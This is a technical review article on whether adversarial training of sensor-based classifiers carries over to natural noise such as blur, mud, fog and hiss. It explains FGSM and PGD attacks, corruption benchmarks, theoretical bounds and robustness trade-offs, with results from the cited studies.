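# Does adversarial training also protect against natural noise? The evidence from images, sound, radio and physical sensors

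## Adversarial perturbations, natural noise and what transfer between them would mean

Machine-learning models that use sensor data are exposed to disturbances nobody planned, such as mud on a car's camera lens, traffic noise behind a spoken command to a phone, or a second transmitter starting up on a radio channel that a receiver is monitoring. In each case, the model can get the answer wrong even when much of the information it needs is still there.

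Adversarial training was developed for security. It teaches a model to withstand small changes to its input that an attacker has computed to fool it. Some researchers hold that the same training also helps against disturbances like mud, traffic and interference, even if the model never met them in training. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued for a version of this for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They described errors under attack and errors under random noise as "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", and expected progress on the first to bring progress on the second. Later, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) extended the idea to recorded sound.

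Natural disturbances are tedious to collect. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) describes smearing dirt on a lens, sending a driver out for a while and then starting again, which still left no clean copy of the same scenes for comparison. A computer can generate attacks from the model and the ordinary training data. If defending against attacks also made models robust to natural disturbances, one procedure would serve both security and reliability.

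But the survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cites work in which adversarial training made models worse on some naturally shifted datasets. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) treats such a trade-off as the conventional view but argues that adversarial perturbations can help in specific regimes.

### Attacks, and training against them

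An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a particular model err. Random noise is statistically independent of both the input and the model (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*).

Calling a perturbation "small" requires a measure of its size, called a norm. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can be written as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a perturbation is a list of the same length that is added to it. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry, ignoring sign. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. A common choice for such images is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which allows every number to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

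Mud doesn't fit this scheme well. A small splash that changes 100 of the 3,072 numbers by 0.5 leaves about 97% of the image unchanged, but the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.5, about 16 times that radius.

Adversarial training looks for model weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

where x is an input, y its correct label, δ a perturbation and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximum picks the most damaging perturbation within the radius. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the average loss on those worst cases falls. Ordinary training is the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

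For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, at least not at a bearable cost, so training relies on approximate attacks. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss. The next step is to differentiate that loss with respect to the numbers in the image, where ordinary training would differentiate with respect to the weights. The result gives, for each number, the direction in which a slight change raises the loss. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves every number by exactly ε:

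$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\right)$$

The method then clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of that range. It does so much damage because all the small changes push the output in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

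Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same thing in several smaller steps:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient there and take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result lies outside the radius, move it back to the nearest permitted point. This is the projection.
4. Compute a new gradient at the new point and repeat.

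"PGD-20" means twenty rounds of projected gradient descent, though the attack increases the loss despite its name. Adversarial training runs one of these attacks inside the training loop. For every batch, it attacks the current model and updates the weights on the attacked inputs. It then has to attack again because the weights have changed.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) estimate that one-step adversarial training takes about twice as much computing time as ordinary training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put adversarial training in general at up to fifty times as much. One-step training has a known failure in which the model learns to resist FGSM but remains highly vulnerable to PGD. Kireev and colleagues report that one step works as well as many at small radii.

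Adversarial training can work well as a defence against attacks. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained the network on random noise of the same size, which had little effect. The error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

The transfer claim runs in the opposite direction, and the same paper gives a short argument for it. The worst loss within the radius is an upper bound on the average loss under any random noise that stays within the radius, so lowering the worst loss far enough must also lower the average. But the argument covers only noise within the radius, and it assumes that the attack used in training finds something close to the worst case. Most natural noise lies well outside the radius. Kireev and colleagues found that a standard set of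 artificial image disturbances had ℓ2 norms about ten times the radius of 0.1 used in training, so any protection against them needs another explanation.

Two other techniques have "adversarial" in their names, but neither computes a worst-case change to an input. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks, one trained to produce artificial samples and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Uřičář and colleagues used GANs to make training data by adding realistic mud to clean pictures. In domain-adversarial training, an auxiliary classifier is trained to identify an input's source, such as which of two microphones recorded it, from the main model's internal features. The main model is trained to produce features that prevent the classifier from doing this.

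### Kinds of natural noise

Natural noise is any disturbance of an input that nobody chose in order to fool the model. This definition depends on the disturbance's origin, but how it changes the input's numerical values matters more for the model. Mud in an image and hiss in a recording change those values in very different ways.

| Effect on the input | Simple formula | Camera | Microphone | Radio receiver |
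|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random values everywhere | x + n | grain in low light | hiss | thermal noise |
| Filtering | h ∗ x | defocus, motion blur | muffling, room echo | reflections off buildings |
| Shift in level or contrast | ax + b | fog, glare | wrong gain setting | fading |
| Covering | (1 − m)x + ms | mud, snow on the lens | dropouts | lost samples |
| Structured competing signal | x + s | reflection in a windscreen | traffic, a second talker | a second transmitter |

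In the formulas, n is random, h is a filter that blends each value with its neighbours, a and b are constants, m is a mask with values from 0 to 1, and s is some other signal.

The top row is closest to what an attacker does, because every value changes a little. Filtering mostly removes fine detail. A shift in contrast changes all the values together, so it can have a large norm and still leave every shape recognisable to a person. Even so, Kireev and colleagues found that every method they compared, including adversarial training, lost accuracy on fog and reduced contrast.

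Covering a sensor is different again because it can destroy information. No training method can recover a pedestrian hidden behind opaque mud; at best, the model can guess from the rest of the scene. Semi-transparent dirt is a milder case. In one picture from Uřičář and colleagues, a model still detects a bus behind a water drop but loses the road surface in the same region. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) rates the effect of contamination on a scale from 0 to 5, with cameras affected most at 5, followed by laser rangefinders (lidar) at 3 and radar at 2.

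A competing signal adds to the input, as hiss does, but it has patterns of its own, often of the kind the model responds to. For example, a speech recogniser may transcribe the words of a second voice.

Real disturbances mix these effects. A raindrop on a lens covers part of the view and blurs what shows through. For images, most researchers use the common corruptions from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). These are fifteen artificial disturbances, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital processing, each at five severities. The benchmark deliberately leaves out worst-case perturbations.

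A distribution shift is a broader concept, covering any systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In one example from *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, a misleading cue accompanies the right answer in 95% of the training data, but the test data are balanced, so the cue no longer predicts the answer. Accuracy drops even if nothing has disturbed the test images.

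Many papers count corruptions as one kind of distribution shift, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the term for any change that preserves the meaning of the input. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) follows this broad usage but reports "synthetic" shifts, meaning corruptions, separately from "natural" ones, such as a test set that other people collected afresh. This separation is useful because a gain on artificial blur does not guarantee a gain on new photographs. For natural variation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) drops the norm and trains instead against learned models of how a particular nuisance changes the data.

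### How to test for transfer

Transfer means that adversarial training improves performance on natural noise without training for it directly. Ford and colleagues define the two kinds of robustness involved using E, the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly disturbed input falls outside E. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input lies farther than ε from the nearest point of E. Adversarial training pushes E away from the clean data, and the claim is that fewer randomly disturbed inputs then fall inside E. The definitions assume that the disturbance leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is no longer reasonable once mud hides the whole object.

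The basic experiment is to train the same network twice on the same data, once normally and once adversarially, and then test both versions on noise that was not used in training. Comparing two off-the-shelf models is less reliable because they may differ in size, data or training time, any of which could cause a difference in their results.

A gain also counts as transfer only if the model did not see the test noise during training. Uřičář and colleagues trained a model to label every pixel of a street scene and scored it by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. When trained on clean pictures, it scored 56.6% on clean pictures and 34.8% on artificially soiled ones. Training on soiled pictures raised the score on soiled pictures to 48.2%. This gain is useful, but it is not evidence of transfer because the model was trained on the same kind of disturbance it was tested on.

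A good experiment compares the ordinary and adversarially trained models with a third, trained with noise augmentation, which means adding random noise to the training inputs. Without this third model, a gain over ordinary training is weak evidence, because ordinary networks are so easily disrupted that quite different changes to their training make them more robust. Adding random noise takes almost no extra computation, so if it works as well as adversarial training, the computationally intensive search for the worst case has contributed nothing.

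Training with noise needs as much tuning as the adversarial training it is compared with. On small photographs with common corruptions, Kireev and colleagues measured 74.6% accuracy for ordinary training and 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Adding Gaussian noise to every training image gave 80.5%, while adding it to only half of each batch gave 85.0%. Adversarial training therefore beats one noise baseline by 2.9 points and loses to the other by 1.6, although the baselines differ only in the share of images given noise, a detail that a paper might not report.

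The reason seems to be that a model can adapt too closely to one strength of noise. When every training image carried noise of the same strength, the loss was lowest near that strength and higher on both cleaner and noisier images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) had already tuned the strength and left half of each batch clean. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) varies the strength during training, for much the same reason.

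However, the noise baseline also has an unfair advantage, because it is trained on Gaussian noise, which is one of the fifteen test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues note that dropping Gaussian noise from the test does not solve the problem, because training on it also helps with other kinds of noise. Separate results for blur, weather and compression are more informative than the average, since they overlap much less with random noise.

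The adversarial radius also needs tuning, and choosing it on the test corruptions would leak information about the test. Kireev and colleagues chose it that way, but checked afterwards that a separate set of validation corruptions led to the same results.

### Measures

Corruption accuracy is the share of correct answers averaged over the common corruptions and their severities, 75 combinations in all. Clean accuracy is the share on undisturbed test inputs. Some papers combine the two. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports relative degradation, which is clean accuracy minus corruption accuracy, divided by clean accuracy. This measure can make a poor model look better than a good one. A model that falls from 60% to 54% loses a tenth of its accuracy, while one that falls from 90% to 70% loses more than a fifth, even though the second is more accurate on both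 clean and corrupted inputs.

Calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier assigns a probability of 90% to each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them should be right. To compute the usual version, one groups the predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Low calibration error matters when a car's camera has a dirty lens, because the classifier's confidence should then fall along with its accuracy. Low calibration error is not enough by itself, since Kireev and colleagues point out that a classifier giving every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated, even though it is useless.

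The standard measure for speech recognition is word error rate (WER), the number of words the recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If somebody says "turn on the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "turn the chicken light", it has dropped one word and substituted another. That is two errors in five spoken words, a WER of 40%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

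The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes the test conditions for sound and radio. It is signal power divided by noise power, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise. At 0 the two are equal, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the signal. Because the ratio measures only the amount of noise, steady hiss and a second talker can both have a ratio of 0 decibels and still pose very different problems for a speech recogniser.

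## What has been proved about random noise and worst-case perturbations

Most of the proofs start from a linear classifier, which separates inputs into two classes with one flat boundary. For such a classifier, tolerance of Gaussian noise is proportional to tolerance of attacks, so improving one always improves the other. Real networks are not linear, and how far this result holds for them depends on the shape of the boundary and the kind of noise.

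### Flat decision boundaries

Take a clean image that the classifier gets right, at a distance D from the boundary, and add Gaussian noise: an independent random change to every number, each with standard deviation σ. Nearly all of this noise runs parallel to the boundary and makes no difference. Only the component pointing straight at the boundary matters, and that component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. The classifier errs when the component exceeds D, so the error rate μ is

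$$\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for D gives the formula that Ford and colleagues use for the distance to the nearest error:

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Suppose the classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√d, where d is the number of dimensions, which comes to 5.54 for a colour image of 3,072 numbers. So a classifier can correctly classify 99% of images with random perturbations of that length and still have an error more than twenty times closer. In three dimensions, the typical length would be only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error.

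The formula also implies that doubling the distance to 0.47 at the same σ would require cutting the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already worked out how the gap grows with the dimension d. For a linear classifier, random noise has to be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the answer. If an attacker can search for the worst perturbation only within m randomly chosen directions, the factor is roughly √(d/m). When m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a photograph. In one demonstration, they built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and a network labelled the perturbed image a pineapple.

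For curved boundaries, the same scaling holds if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, at the point where that ball is smallest. A smaller ball means higher curvature. Their condition is strict for fully random noise, where m is 1. With 3,072 dimensions, the ball's radius must be at least 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

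They tested the scaling on four networks, with m ranging from d down to d/100, and the average ratio of measured to predicted tolerance stayed between 1.00 and 1.10. Rough estimates of curvature, taken from two-dimensional slices, met the condition for m as small as d/1000. This is good evidence for noise that is mostly random, but it doesn't cover fully random noise, for which the condition is even stricter. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices through a single network that range from flat to highly curved, depending on the directions chosen.

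The theorem describes a given classifier and doesn't guarantee that adversarial training leaves the boundary flat, so the √d ratio may change during training. If the ratio stayed fixed, robustness to worst-case perturbations would transfer to random noise, because doubling the distance to the boundary would also double the amount of random noise the classifier tolerates.

Ford and colleagues checked this on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line predicted by the linear formula. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, because its errors were farther away than its noise tolerance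 would suggest.

On average, adversarial training and noise augmentation both increased the distance to the nearest error and the tolerance of Gaussian noise. Adversarial training increased the distance more, but noise augmentation increased noise tolerance more and takes less compute.

For individual images the formula gives the right scale and not much more. In one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies came out as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to aim at any class found an error at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. For a CIFAR-10 picture the nearest error that the attack found was at 0.159, about twice the stated prediction of 0.081. (The error rate printed beside that prediction, 0.21%, would actually give about 0.11.)

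### A bound for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption of a flat boundary. The ordinary isoperimetric inequality is about fences: among all plots of land with a given area, a circular one needs the least fencing. The Gaussian version is about probability. Take a set E that a noisy image falls into with probability μ, and enlarge it by adding every point within a distance ε. The inequality gives the least probability that the enlarged set can have:

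$$P\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,E)\le\varepsilon\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\varepsilon/\sigma\right)$$

Half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary, grow the least. Let E be the set of all errors, with μ below one half. The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so for any classifier, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most this value. In the earlier example, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, even though the classifier gets 99% of them right.

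Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy, and compared the median distance with this limit. All five models were already close to it. They concluded that adversarial training had made the CIFAR-10 network more robust to small perturbations mainly by lowering its error rate in Gaussian noise.

The inequality also implies that if most noisy images at σ = 0.1 have no error within a distance of 0.23, the error rate in that noise must be below 1%. Ford and colleagues take this to mean that better adversarial robustness must bring better noise robustness. However, adversarial training removes errors near clean images, and the implication requires that there be none near most noisy images.

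A typical noisy copy of an image can be close to an error even when the clean image is far from one. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of some clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside that ball. The typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the inequality, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. Ruling out error regions of this shape takes evidence about real networks, which the comparison with the linear formula provides.

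A low error rate in noise also does not guarantee safety from attack. The inequality gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error but no lower bound, so a thin region of errors with almost no probability can still lie close to a clean image.

Both the formula and the inequality are about Gaussian noise of equal strength in every dimension. Sensor grain, hiss and a receiver's thermal noise roughly fit that description, but blur, fog, mud and a second talker do not.

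### The digit classifier that gained only one kind of robustness

There is a known exception even for Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one released by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which had been adversarially trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The figures are accuracies.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
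| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise (scattered pixels replaced) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise confined to the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network resists small ℓ∞ attacks but does worse than the ordinary one under three of the four kinds of random disturbance. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the reason in a network trained the same way. Most pixels in a digit image are black (value zero), and the attacks in training could raise them by at most 0.3. The first layer had learned to filter out values below that threshold, so an attacker who has to stay under 0.3 cannot affect the output through most of the pixels.

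Gaussian noise has no such limit, and at σ = 0.3 it lifts about one black pixel in six above the threshold. The filter defends well against the exact attack used in training, but it also makes the boundary far from flat. Networks have less opportunity to use such a filter on photographs, since few are mostly pure black, but the example refutes any general claim that ℓ∞ robustness implies noise robustness.

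### Bounding the loss over nearby distributions

Another argument comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which means training a model to do well on every data distribution within some distance of the training distribution. This argument does not involve Gaussian noise, and if it applied, it would also cover mud and fog.

The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance. To compute it, pair the inputs of one distribution with those of the other so as to keep the differences within pairs small. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest difference that the best pairing still leaves. If it is at most r, every input from the shifted distribution Q has a partner from the training distribution P within r, and as long as partners share a label,

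$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(x)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}L(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side, so the argument that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for random noise within the radius extends to every such Q, whatever caused the shift.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, turned this into a guarantee for a model trained on a finite sample. Suppose that perturbations of size up to 2r change the loss on the n training inputs by at most s on average. Then with probability at least 1 − q, the worst expected loss over all distributions within r differs from the training loss by at most

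$$s + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2B/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/q)}{n}}$$

where M is the largest possible loss and B is the diameter of the data, measured by adding up the differences in all dimensions. A second result shows that adversarial training reaches a suitably robust model, provided, among other things, that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation.

Yi and colleagues count it as an advantage that the bound does not grow with the size of the network, but the exponent makes it useless for images. Until the square root drops below 1, the bound guarantees only that the loss is no larger than its maximum. For 32 by 32 colour images, B can be as large as 3,072. With that B and the common radius of 8/255 for r, the square root drops below 1 only if n, the number of training images, has more than twenty million digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Even if B were a hundred times smaller,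 n would need over 200,000 digits.

This objection doesn't apply to the simpler inequality above, since one can estimate its right-hand side by attacking the model on fresh test data. But the noise must also be "near" in the required sense, and natural noise mostly isn't. The small splash of mud described earlier far exceeds the common ℓ∞ radius, and its ℓ2 norm is 5, fifty times the ℓ2 radius of 0.1 that Kireev and colleagues used in training. A faint haze that raises all 3,072 numbers by 0.1 has an ℓ∞ norm about three times the common radius and an ℓ2 norm of 5.5.

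The best pairing could match a hazy picture with a different, paler clear picture instead of its own clear original. But a close match is unlikely, because thousands of values would have to be similar. Yi and colleagues themselves exclude shifts as large as the one from photographs to cartoons.

They also prove a version for the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages the squared differences within pairs and so allows a few to be large. If mud changes one image in a hundred by an ℓ2 norm of 5, the distribution moves by at most 0.5. This looks more promising for natural noise, but the guarantee depends partly on muddy images being rare, so it doesn't cover a camera whose lens has been dirty all day.

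Another problem is that ℓ2 distance can be a poor measure of how severe a corruption is. Kireev and colleagues found that for elastic distortion, one of the common corruptions, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image falls as severity rises. LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual similarity, tracked severity better. A guarantee stated in ℓ2 distance can therefore cover the more damaging version of a corruption but not the milder one.

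In Yi and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 at the highest corruption severity, ℓ∞ adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 57.8% to 73.8%, although it lowered accuracy on fog and low contrast. The theorem can't explain the average gain, because most of the corrupted images are too far from the originals for it to apply.

### When robustness to one change costs robustness to another

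Tramèr and Boneh proved that resisting one type of perturbation can rule out resisting another. Their proof uses an invented task with two labels, +1 and −1. The task has one strong feature, which equals the label most of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is random noise with standard deviation 1, whose mean is shifted slightly, by η, towards the label.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius below 1 cannot flip that feature's sign, but an attacker who may change a single feature by 2 can. A classifier can instead add up the weak features. Their sum averages 200 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. Changing one feature by 2 moves the sum by at most 2, but shifting every feature by 0.04 against the label moves it by 400 and usually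 reverses the answer.

The theorem applies to every classifier. The error rate, averaged over an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η and an attack whose changes add up to at most 2 (the ℓ1 norm), is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. A similar result holds for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts of the image, where the lower limit on the error rate approaches 50% as the number of possible positions grows.

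Sparse and spatial changes also occur naturally. Specks of dirt alter a few pixels by a lot, and a knock to a camera rotates and shifts the whole picture. But both theorems assume an attacker who picks the most harmful change. In the example above, a speck landing at random would have a 1 in 10,001 chance of hitting the strong feature. The proofs therefore show that ℓ∞ robustness need not extend to sparse or spatial attacks, but they leave open whether it makes a model worse at handling accidental changes of the same kinds.

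On CIFAR-10 the conflict was milder than in the invented task. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 classified 71% of images correctly under those attacks and about 9% under the worst small rotation and shift. Under the worst rotation and shift, an ordinary network classified 5.9% correctly, and one trained on rotations and shifts about 83%. So ℓ∞ training did not reduce robustness to rotations and shifts, but it gave almost no protection against them. Networks trained against two types of attack at once usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against a single type.

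The conflict with the most direct bearing on natural conditions involves spurious features, cues that go along with the right answer in the training data without determining it. The background of a photograph is the usual example. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved for a linear model that adversarial training can increase reliance on such cues. The model predicts a number from Gaussian features, some of which ("core" features) determine the target while others merely correlate with them. If e² is the model's ordinary expected squared error and w its weights, the expected loss under attack equals

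$$(1-c^2)\,e^2+\left(c\,e+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\right)^2,\qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

The term ε‖w‖* is the most an attacker can change the prediction. Here ‖w‖* is the largest absolute value among the weights for ℓ1 attacks, their Euclidean length for ℓ2 attacks, and the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks.

For example, a model may have one core feature and three spurious ones that follow it almost perfectly in training. It can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 1/4 on each of the four, and its predictions will be nearly the same. Spreading the weight halves the weight vector's Euclidean length and cuts its largest entry to a quarter, so ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks do less damage. The weights still sum to 1, so ℓ∞ attacks do as much damage as before. But ℓ∞ training also favours a spurious feature if it varies on a larger scale than the core feature. If its range is three times as large, a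 weight of 1/3 on it alone gives nearly the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature.

Spreading the weight across features makes sense while the correlation holds. When Moayeri and colleagues disturbed the correlation in simulations with two core and three spurious features, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones. The theorem is therefore about a kind of distribution shift, and does not cover grain, blur or fog that affects the object and its background alike.

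Their experiments are consistent with this. They tested twenty networks of a common design, ResNet, in two sizes, adversarially trained with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at five radii each. On the ImageNet version of the common corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact, accuracy on the corrupted images was a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy across all the models. On ObjectNet, a set of photos people took of household objects in their own homes from unusual angles, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower clean accuracy would explain.

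Two further tests changed the backgrounds directly:

- In ImageNet-9, the experimenters pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from a random one. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks suffered more than the ordinary network from random backgrounds, as did five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. For the larger ResNet trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, against 9.7% after ordinary training.
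- In Waterbirds, 95% of the training pictures show water birds over water and land birds over land. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on these pictures. When they swapped the backgrounds, all of the ℓ2-trained networks and 60% of the ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy than the ordinary network.

The linear analysis predicts this difference between the two norms. The ObjectNet result is harder to interpret because its photographs differ from the training data in viewpoint and rotation as well as background.

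The constant fraction on the common corruptions also fits poorly with Yi and colleagues' finding that ℓ2 training raised average accuracy on the same ImageNet corruptions from 15.0% to 36.3%. Their ordinary network may have been a poor baseline, since Ford and colleagues measured 38.8% for a different ordinary network on that benchmark.

More recently, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* narrowed the conditions under which the trade-off occurs. It analyzes a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, varying how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training and how cleanly each feature separates the two classes. To simplify the mathematics, it replaces adversarial training with a single round, in which a first classifier generates the attacks and a second one trains on the attacked data.

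With moderately biased training data, small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on balanced test data over a wide range of settings. With heavily biased data, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently help at either level of bias. Simulations with full adversarial training showed the same pattern. But all the data were synthetic, and nobody has a good way to measure how separable the core and spurious features are in real photographs, so practitioners cannot yet tell which case applies to their data.

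## Training experiments on artificially corrupted photographs

The proofs mostly cover Gaussian noise and changes smaller than natural ones usually are. Researchers have tested whether adversarial training also helps with blur, snow or compression by training networks and counting their errors on artificially corrupted photographs. Their results conflicted for several years, largely because the studies used perturbations of different sizes. Training against perturbations as large as those used in security research can make a network worse on corrupted images, while training against much smaller ones can make it better. Even with the smaller perturbations, methods that need less computation usually do as well or better.

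### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built both test sets by applying the common corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. With fifteen corruptions at five severities, that makes 750,000 small pictures and 3.75 million larger ones. The corruptions are:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels).
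- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Many ImageNet papers report the mean corruption error (mCE) instead of accuracy. If E is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s,

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

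AlexNet, a network from 2012, therefore scores 100%, and lower is better. ResNet-50, used in many of the ImageNet experiments below, scores 76.7%, which means it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it makes only a little over half as many. CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet, so papers on CIFAR-10-C usually report plain accuracy.

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the paper, ruled out training on any of the test corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this, and researchers who do it should say so. That version allows training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and provides four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and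 colour saturation.

Averages from different papers are not always comparable because they may cover different corruptions. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise and frost out of their CIFAR-10-C average and included speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) treats all nineteen corruptions as part of ImageNet-C.

### Early results

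Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a benefit from adversarial logit pairing, a defence against attacks that trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and an attacked copy. They took a public ResNet-50 that others had fine-tuned this way on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and showed it short sequences in which a picture gradually tilts, brightens or blurs. The fine-tuned network's predictions changed 41% less often than an ordinary network's.

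Later papers cite this as evidence that adversarial training helps with common corruptions, but the 41% measures the stability of predictions, not their accuracy. A network that gave every picture the same label would be perfectly stable. Other researchers had already broken adversarial logit pairing as a defence, so it is doubtful that resistance to attacks produced the benefit.

Ford and colleagues found that an ordinary network averaged 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while a publicly available adversarially trained network averaged 80.9%. They also trained networks on images with random noise added, drawing a new noise strength for each image between zero and a maximum. With a maximum σ of 0.1, average accuracy was 81.2%, slightly better than with adversarial training, but with a maximum of 0.4 it was 74.7%, worse than the ordinary network.

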